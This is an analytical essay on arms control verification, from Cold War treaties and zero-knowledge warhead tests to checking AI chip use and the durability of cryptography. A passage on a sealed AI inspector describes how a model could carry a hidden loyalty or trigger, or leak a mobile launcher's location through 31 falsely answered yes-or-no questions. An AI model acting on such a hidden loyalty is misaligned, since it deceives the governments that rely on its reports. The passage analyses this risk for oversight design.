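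An episode from 1962 mostly supports Panda and McKeon. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), a committee of President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed any ban on weapons in space, partly because the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Kennedy overruled them, questioning whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects" and asking what its own detection systems could do instead. He still considered verification relevant, but he was willing to accept much less of it than his advisers were.

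The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on highly intrusive inspections. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. It argues that these inspections kept the treaty going without trust, but does not explain why Moscow agreed to them.

Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure what it will do, although political scientists usually associate uncertainty with conflict. Suppose, for example, that an agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections, but only 4 with them, because it finds out early. Inspections also reduce the state's payoff by 2, whether or not the rival cheats. Signing nothing is worth 0.

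| Chance that the rival will comply | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −4.6 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 6.6 |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat should sign nothing, and one that is almost sure of its rival's good faith does better without inspections. In between, only an agreement with inspections is worth having. To go from refusing any agreement to accepting one with inspections, a state only has to become less certain that its rival will cheat, even if it still sees that rival as an enemy. Vaynman calls this path "risking". Her other path, "hedging", starts from good relations. States that used to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and write it down, usually with some modest reporting.

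The 1987 treaty fits the first path. At a meeting with Reagan that September, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, though she admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

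AI would matter most in the middle of the table. If it reduced the burden of inspections from 2 to 1, an inspected agreement would be worth signing once the chance of compliance passed about 36%, down from 43%. But that burden includes whatever a rival learns about a state's weaknesses. If smarter analysis let the rival learn more and raised the burden to 5, the threshold would rise to about 64%, and an agreement with even odds of compliance would no longer be worth signing.

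Panda and McKeon urge people to do the technical work before a political opportunity seems likely, because nobody can schedule the change of leadership or scandal that might create one. The opportunity may not last, since the next upheaval can bring in a government that wants to leave the agreement.

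## The case that rivalry would outlast better verification

Sceptics can accept that AI will make monitoring cheaper and more accurate and still expect rivalry to continue. Some doubt that governments will punish the cheating they detect, or that hostile states want a meaningful agreement at all. The most fully developed objection is that monitoring close enough to reassure one side often endangers the other.

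### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, thought people worried too much about catching violations and too little about what would follow. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating. In "After Detection—What?" (1961), he pointed out that a state planning to cheat can prepare to escape the penalty as well as detection.

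Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to a detected treaty violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because its "memory is so short", and thought injured governments would hesitate to impose sanctions that might upset policies they cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the pre-treaty balance, and punitive measures, which go further. If a cheater expects only restoration, its gamble is "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but the victim must pay for more weapons and risk a fiercer arms race.

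Iklé's bet is somewhat weaker than he made it sound. The prospect of losing an agreement's benefits deters a cheater only if the victim is willing to let the agreement collapse, and between the world wars Britain and France were not. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from an American institute critical of arms control, notes that for several years after 1919 the Allies could inspect almost any place in Germany at any time. Evidence of violations piled up, but the Allied governments did little. Even Philip Noel-Baker, a lifelong campaigner for disarmament, wrote that the inspection system had not failed, but that nobody had enforced it after 1925.

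Governments have since created more ways to respond to cheating. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling disputes. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea towards a nuclear deal in the 1990s, but North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Roberts also noticed that states show little interest in punishing cheating that does not threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq.

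### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued that states can agree on arms control only when they need it least, because the hostility that makes limits necessary also keeps them from agreeing. He therefore expected arms control to come after relations had improved.

Gray's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), a posthumous collection, opens with a 1982 essay that explains his reasoning. He argued that the Soviet-American arms race grew out of a political quarrel over geopolitics and ideology. Soviet forces grew according to five-year plans, he wrote, and Moscow responded more to the overall level of American military effort than to particular weapons. American officials had nonetheless come to see the arms race as a system of its own, in which each new weapon provoked a counter-weapon, and so thought they could control it without settling the quarrel. If Gray was right,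 the security dilemma explains less of the competition than Jervis thought, and reassurance about a rival's weapons would remove less of the motive to arm.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the argument to Russia and China, which he believes are arming to displace the United States as the leading power. Dodge, writing in August 2026, adds that the United States stopped nuclear testing and cut its forces after the Cold War without similar restraint in return. She thinks the country would probably be safer with no treaties than with the kind it usually signs.

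Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States signed while Soviet breaches of earlier treaties remained unresolved. But the first round of talks on those missiles failed in 1983, and the second succeeded under a new Soviet leader, so Gray's followers can say that politics changed first. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* adds that restraint in arming can itself improve relations. The paradox is hard to test, because after any agreement a sceptic can say that relations must have been good enough.

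Hostility does not fully explain the lack of agreements. Even bitter enemies waste money if they race to a balance of power that they could have agreed on at the start. Fearon's puzzle about why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the costs of war applies to weapons too.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because of a transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance can also help a rival to attack. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that states fear secret cheating, but that leaves open why a state would refuse inspectors who could end the secrecy.

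In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend money trying to build a new weapon. At any point, A can turn to war or an arms race, both of which are costly. Monitors make A more likely to notice that B is arming, but they may also improve A's prospects in a war.

A deal must first meet a transparency requirement, which is that A's chance of noticing is high enough to keep B honest. Leaving out a small discount for the future, B will comply if

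(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of effort produces the weapon, k is the cost of the effort, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. S is the value the deal saves, and so the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

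Suppose 100 is at stake. Without a deal the two states fight or race, which leaves A with 70 and B with 20 and destroys the other 10. With the new weapon B would get 80. Each attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. S is then 10 and G is 60, so A needs about a 44% chance of detecting each attempt.

The deal must also meet a security requirement, which limits how much A may learn. B can always expel the monitors and openly try for the weapon. That option is worth 25 to B (a 10% chance of 80 plus a 90% chance of 20, minus the cost of 1). B must therefore get at least 25 from the deal, which leaves A with 75 at most. If the monitors' findings would allow A to get more than 75 by attacking, A will not keep the deal, so B will not let the monitors in.

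Whether any level of monitoring meets both requirements depends on what else the monitors would learn:

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting each attempt | A's payoff from attacking if B keeps its other secrets elsewhere | A's payoff from attacking if B keeps them at the same sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 70 | 70 |
| Limited inspections | 40% | 71 | 76 |
| Extensive inspections | 70% | 73 | 82 |

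If B keeps its other secrets away from the inspected sites, extensive inspections make a deal possible. The required chance of detection rises somewhat as openness strengthens A, but 70% is still enough. If the secrets are at the same sites, no deal is possible, because even limited inspections reveal too much and have too low a chance of detection.

Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly A would respond. If A detects cheating at once, it is no worse off than with no deal. This assumes that A stays as ready to respond as before, but a state that closes its weapons factories during a long agreement will respond more slowly. The model also assumes that each state knows what the other would gain or lose from war, so it leaves out private doubts about a rival's will to fight.

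In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, B stays closed to inspectors even though A already knows that B is arming. B does this to protect its prospects in a war, not to hide its weapons programme. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, which Washington failed to appreciate before it invaded Iraq in 2003.

### How well the cases fit

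Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore did without inspectors. Armies could expand quickly by calling up conscripts, and civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so limits on either would have needed close inspection, which Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

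Dodge's figures cast some doubt on the naval half of this story. Spies could count ships much more easily than they could determine their tonnage. Germany announced that the battleship Bismarck, covered by a later agreement with Britain, would displace 35,000 tons. It actually displaced 41,700, which the Admiralty did not fully accept until more than a year after the British had sunk the ship. The cruiser Admiral Hipper was about 45% over its declared 10,000 tons.

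A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 because satellites were not yet good enough to verify it. By 1972 satellites were good enough, and the two powers signed SALT I, their first strategic arms limitation agreement, which involved no inspections.

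The 1987 treaty needed inspectors because mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed close monitoring of one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

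Together with the dispute over Iraq, these contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off clearly arose in rivalries that mattered, but Coe and Vaynman examine only a handful of cases, which they chose themselves. The records are good evidence that the trade-off made governments worry about inspections and sometimes refuse them, but weaker evidence that it decided whether a deal happened. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity largely from what officials thought while deciding whether to sign. A leader who wants a treaty has a reason to find inspections harmless, so Moscow may have stopped fearing inspectors because it wanted a deal.

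### Technologies that look alike and turn up everywhere

Vaynman's later paper with Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explains SALT I differently, attributing its success to changes in the missiles, not to better satellites. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in silos and its larger space rockets took off from well-known centres, so American analysts could now tell them apart.

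Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access. When a technology is everywhere, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them:

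| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States may accept intrusive inspections: nuclear material, chemical weapons | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

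Satellites show how a technology can enter the dead zone, where weapons are hard to tell apart from peaceful technology and inspections would reveal too much. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials thought they could recognize such a weapon. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Washington refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites supported so many military and commercial activities that the Reagan administration considered disclosing information about them an "unacceptable risk".

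Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one until somebody examines its inner workings, and that examination may reveal a great deal about other weapons and products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that states regulate how others use it instead. Bad behaviour is easier to observe than a hidden capability, but the victim can respond only after being harmed.

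Their evidence does not support such a firm forecast. Their 24 cases exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much of AI fits that description. Only five of the cases fall in the dead zone. Negotiators can also limit an agreement to one part of a technology. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, yet states accepted inspections of nuclear material because the plants that make it are few and largely separate from everything else. An agreement covering only the largest AI training sites might work in the same way if those sites did little else, but it would be much harder if the same data centres also served armies, hospitals and banks.

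### Counting missiles and aiming at them

A state needs to know how many missiles its rival has to verify a limit on them, but it needs to know where they are to destroy them in a first strike. Silos do not move, so counting them again reveals little. Mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding, so a surveillance system that tracks each one to avoid counting it twice also produces a list of targets.

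Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival can destroy 90% of those it locates. If the rival locates half of them, 55 will survive an attack. If AI-assisted surveillance locates 98, only about 12 will survive. The better surveillance makes the rival's count almost perfect, but it also gives the state new reasons to build more launchers, hide them better or fire early in a crisis.

Coe and Vaynman think this fear helped shape the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, since access to those bases might have helped the United States bomb them. But inspections can also weaken the motive to attack. In the 1960s West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They also saw that inspections would show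 Moscow they were not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to strike.

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, because a state that can check from a distance does not have to ask for access. Their view may be too hopeful if the same sensors can find mobile missiles. A state cannot turn away satellites as it can inspectors, so it would become more vulnerable whether or not it signed an agreement.

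### Which objections better monitoring could answer

Making inspections more discreet would ease the trade-off far more than making them cheaper, which would do little. Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of monitoring out of their model because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of an arms race. An AI verifier that revealed only whether a state was complying would remove the trade-off from their model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, are designed for the same purpose. Each state would still have to trust the verifier to report its rival's cheating and to protect its own secrets.

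A discreet verifier could also examine an AI system's inner workings without revealing them to a rival state, which might make some agreements on AI possible. But it could not slow the conversion of civilian systems into weapons. If a state can convert a permitted system within hours, a report that it is complying today does little to reassure its rival about tomorrow. Discretion would not fully protect mobile missiles either. Even if a verifier reported only the total number of launchers, the rival could still look for them with its own satellites.

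Better monitoring would help less with Iklé's problem of how to respond once cheating is detected. Roberts found that America's allies often distrusted its evidence of cheating, and that some governments found it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. A verifier that everyone trusted would remove that excuse, but governments would still have to accept the drawbacks of punishing the cheater.

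How far better verification could answer Gray's argument depends on why states arm. Rivals willing to accept the present balance of power could use reliable monitoring to maintain it at a lower cost. A government that expects to win the arms race, and wants what winning would bring, has no reason to sign an agreement, however good the monitoring is.

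## Checking compliance without exposing military secrets

The trade-off between transparency and security would disappear if inspectors could learn only whether a state was keeping an agreement. Physicists have built a small working version of such a test for nuclear warheads, and engineers have designed larger ones for the data centres that train AI. These methods could protect secrets about anything a state presents for inspection, but they cannot detect what it hides from inspectors.

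### A warhead test that never records the design

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or required states to dismantle warheads, would need a way to confirm that the object in a closed container was a real warhead. A neutron radiograph, which is like an X-ray made with neutrons, could confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

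Engineers first tried to hide the measurement inside a machine. In this system, called an information barrier, a computer analyses the sensitive data and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host, which probably keeps the machine between visits, has not rigged it to show green. In the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection equipment so complex that it is difficult for either side to be sure.

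One proposal is never to record the secret at all, an idea that can be explained with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches, so he can be fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob now counts 8,412 marbles in each, he knows the bags were equal. He cannot tell whether each bag held 30 marbles or 300, because he never knew how many were in the buckets before.

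In the version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the host loads each neutron detector in advance with the complement of the count it expects from a genuine warhead. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,000 neutrons. Three detectors behind a warhead might then read as follows:

| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
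|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,120 |
| Right | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a uniform reading of 1,000. The inspectors could have predicted this before they arrived, so they learn nothing about the design. The fake gives a higher reading in the centre. These counts vary randomly by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a reading of 1,120 would be hard to explain by chance.

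The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the host put exactly 700 counts into the left detector, only the other 300 would vary, and an inspector who repeated the test many times could work out the 300 from the size of the variation. The host therefore preloads the detector by exposing it to neutrons, so that the preload varies randomly too. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) explain in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the total then varies exactly as it would if no object had been there.

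A dishonest host could still match the preload to the fake by putting 380 in the centre detector instead of 500. To prevent this, the inspectors test the object alongside a reference warhead they already trust, and choose at random which set of detectors to use on each. A host with one honest preload and one rigged preload has an even chance of being caught in each round. Its chance of passing five rounds is 1 in 32, so Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 95% after the fifth.

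With more objects, the host's best strategy is to cheat on a large scale. Philippe and colleagues consider one reference warhead and nine objects to test, with a 10% chance that a mismatch goes undetected. The host does best if all nine objects are fakes with nine rigged preloads. The one honest preload then has a 10% chance of being assigned to the reference, which produces no mismatch. Any other assignment produces a mismatch, which has a 10% chance of going undetected. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and a second independent round cuts it to less than 4%. A failed attempt may also expose part of the real design, since the readings then show how the fake differs from it.

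### From metal cubes to real warheads

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. They used seven detectors filled with a liquid in which neutrons create visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics, so the host cannot hack them and the inspectors cannot use them to snoop. With nothing in front of it, each detector would have collected about 1,200 bubbles over ten exposures.

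When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the readings were flat apart from the expected noise. The test clearly detected a pattern with its left and right sides swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The result was less clear when aluminium replaced a single steel cube. A genuine object would produce a reading that unusual about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test. Higher counts would make such a substitution easier to detect. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and it involved no nuclear material.

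Later researchers have mostly improved parts of the method. In 2018, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* used simulations to show that slower neutrons could test a warhead's fissile core in under a second. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) addresses the risk that the host secretly swaps the detectors. The inspectors make detectors with an intricate internal structure, shine a laser into them at secret points and angles, and record the patterns of light that come out. When they repeat this after the inspection, a substitute would give different patterns. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) uses a neural network to evaluate measurements that stay encrypted throughout. According to its introduction, decades of research have not fully produced an optimal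 protocol.

The hardest part may be getting the reference warhead. The test proves only that the objects are alike, so if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors could do without a reference by checking a few agreed properties, such as whether an object contains a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on tests of this kind from 1996 to 2002. But once the parties fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly how much material it can remove and still pass.

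*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a way to obtain a trustworthy reference warhead. A joint team arrives unannounced at a missile base, picks a warhead at random and takes it away. The warhead is very probably real, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would be disarming itself. But the host has to let foreigners into the base to remove a live nuclear weapon, and both sides have to keep it in sight from then on. It is also unclear where inspectors would find a trusted example of an old design that exists only in storage.

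### Checking what AI chips have been doing

Rules on AI raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. Governments might cap the size of training runs or require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. To check either rule, inspectors must know what thousands of chips have been doing for months. The operator cannot hand over its models, data and code, because a rival that copied them would gain the technology the agreement covers.

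Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts and the existing literature to work out how inspectors might do this. One approach has four steps:

1. The operator logs every job its chips run and saves snapshots of each model during training. It can give the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing useful but would stop matching if anyone changed the log later.
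2. Sensors outside the chips check the log against physical evidence. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, and power meters show how hard the chips are working.
3. The inspectors pick parts of the log at random, and a jointly trusted data centre runs those parts again. If the results differ from the log, somebody has falsified it.
4. The inspectors add up the computing that the confirmed jobs needed, and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

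Re-running a small sample of a log can be enough to detect cheating. If an operator has falsified a tenth of a log's 1,000 segments, re-running 30 of them will expose it about 96% of the time, using 3% of the original computing. But an operator who knows how the check works could design code or data to fool it. AI chips also don't always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and an operator could try to hide falsified results within that allowance.

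Inspectors who check each data centre separately can miss a forbidden training run even if every log is true. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm jobs that used 6.9 million of them, the remaining 0.3 million are far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 6 million. But twenty data centres with the same gap would together have the 6 million, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites and account for nearly all the chip-hours at each.

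Other methods would work on or next to the chip. Built-in security features could make a chip record traces of its activity. This method might eventually have the smallest margin of error, but each state would have to trust the chip's suppliers. Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job the operator had declared.

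A cruder method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to everything else. They could still answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they could not usefully contribute to a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code. The main advantage is the same as with the warhead test, in that nobody has to collect the secret and then protect it.

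Baker and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* give estimates of how close these methods are to use and what they would demand:

| Method | Readiness | Main costs and difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Could begin immediately | Inspectors must enter data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
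| Slower links between groups of chips | Probably need only minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and continued monitoring |
| Secure processors added to chips | One version could be ready to retrofit in under two years | Must resist tampering by a state |
| Network taps, power sensors and re-running | Unsolved technical problems | Making and installing devices, and building trusted data centres |
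| Security features inside chips | Unsolved technical problems | New designs, and possibly replacing existing chips |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance: chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Each could catch what the others missed. But network taps and power sensors would probably both send their data to a trusted data centre for analysis, so a state that corrupted that centre could defeat both. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

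Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That would require major investment in monitoring hardware and at least one data centre that all the parties had verified. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can split training among distant sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies run secret work on the computers under inspection. But they expect verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even after five years.

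These are expert judgements, and nobody has yet built most of the designs and tested them against attack. Still, they make Vaynman and Volpe's earlier forecast that controls on AI face insurmountable obstacles look too sweeping for large data centres. Harack and colleagues largely agree with that forecast for AI-controlled drones and missiles.

### An inspector that forgets

Rerunning a computing job can confirm what a computer did, but not whether a model is dangerous or a research programme has a forbidden purpose. An inspector has to judge that from the evidence, and a human inspector would leave remembering any military secrets it contained. An AI inspector could read all the evidence, report only the agreed answers, and then be deleted.

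This would be a high-security version of the confidential auditor that Forethought proposed. The two governments would choose the AI model together, agree on the questions it would be asked and the answers it could give, and load a copy onto a sealed computer with no outside connection. After it answered, workers would destroy the computer while representatives of both governments watched. Both governments would keep copies of the model that had never seen the evidence, so they could keep studying its behavior.

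*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this kind of arrangement could be very useful because it could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, but that it depends on favourable developments in AI. The two governments also have to trust several things for the inspection to work.

The parties must trust that the model has no hidden loyalty. Shulman has acknowledged that a secret trigger is hard to rule out, and studying a clean copy may not reveal one. They must also know that the model on the sealed computer is the one they agreed on. Some AI chips already have secure areas that can run only approved code and keep the code and its data private, but these may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

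The rival has to trust the evidence as well. The host chooses what the AI reads and could leave out a programme, forge a record or plant text designed to mislead the AI. The AI can ask for a missing document only if another document shows that it exists. Even an honest AI with complete evidence may be unable to answer, because the science of testing AI models for dangerous abilities is at an early stage.

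The host must also trust that the AI's answers will not reveal its secrets. Limiting the AI to yes or no reduces this risk but does not remove it. Russia covers about 17 million square kilometres, which can be divided into 1.7 billion squares 100 metres on a side. A disloyal AI could identify any one of these squares with 31 yes-or-no answers, enough to give away the position of a mobile missile launcher. It would have to answer some questions falsely to do so, and the host might notice. An AI that could also choose its wording, state its confidence or vary how long it took to reply would have many more ways to reveal the position.

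The location of the computer affects who bears most of the risk. In its own building, the host can control every wire and watch the destruction, but the rival has more reason to suspect a rigged result. At a neutral site, the rival can see more, but the host has to send its secrets off-site.

The AI inspector is therefore an elaborate information barrier that reads the secret and then shows the equivalent of a green or red light. This brings back the problem that Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid, and the program is far harder to understand than any that analysed neutron counts. Governments should prefer a physical test or a slow cable where either can answer the question. An AI inspector makes most sense for questions that nothing simpler can answer, and for agreements in which an occasional leak or mistake would not be disastrous.

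### What no proof covers

None of these methods can show that a state has declared everything. If it presents 1,000 warheads and hides 50, all 1,000 can pass a perfect test. To find the hidden 50, its rival has to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and records of how much nuclear material the state has made.

Hidden AI computing may be somewhat easier to find, because advanced chips come from a small number of factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory or count them where they already are, then use cameras to check that they stay in place.

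New chips could also report their location. Several servers would send a chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could let a different machine answer in its place.

The chip count would have to be extremely accurate. If factories have made 10 million advanced chips and inspectors have located 99% of them, 100,000 are still missing. Baker and colleagues class the use of only thousands of chips for several months as large-scale computing. Lost records, broken chips and smuggling before the agreement began could easily produce a gap of that size even if nobody broke the agreement.

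Tampering is a danger at declared sites too. A network tap could have a function hidden from its buyer, and a chip might not match its published design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the physical layout of chips and comparing it with the design files, but say this still needs research. The bubble-detector test has a simpler safeguard. Inspectors choose which detectors to use and can take the others home to examine, so they would probably catch a host that had rigged many of them. Random choice could help in the same way with chips and sensors, although a chip has far more places to hide a flaw than a tube of liquid does.

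### How long cryptography can last

Many of these schemes also depend on cryptography to protect secrets, sign records and show that nobody has altered a log. Most cryptography relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. An agreement meant to last for centuries needs those problems to stay hard, or new ones to be ready if they don't.

AI has already overturned one well-known assumption about hard problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and Anthropic later released its own. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain type can be true. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n, so that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow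 explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out less important factors, the new algorithm takes

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent grows more slowly than n and the hypothesis fails.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the unknown constant hidden in the O and using base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at about 10^77 variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for solving such formulas in practice.

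The refutation does not break any cipher in use. An attacker can try to turn a cipher into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has to describe every step of the encryption as well as the key. If a cipher with a 128-bit key became a formula with 10,000 variables, the new algorithm would take about 2^10,000 steps by the same rough estimate, while trying every key takes 2^128. Fortnow says the algorithm also gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

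The result also does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The security of public-key encryption does not depend on that question, as Recht (2026) points out in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, but on the difficulty of particular problems, such as finding the factors of a large number. The refutation removes support for many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, although their conclusions may still be true.

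Its method has also led to work on problems that cryptographers do use. Within days, researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm for an ordinary computer that attacks elliptic-curve cryptography in less than exponential time, according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* on the Czech site Root.cz. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives a similar attack on some newer systems. The attack works only under particular conditions, and would become faster than existing attacks only at astronomical sizes.

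Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect them.

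Researchers are still studying even the replacements. In November Anthropic released a quantum attack on some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new standards rely on problems of this kind. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break these standards. A group of cryptographers agreed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But they expect the attack to improve, and they advise combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme.

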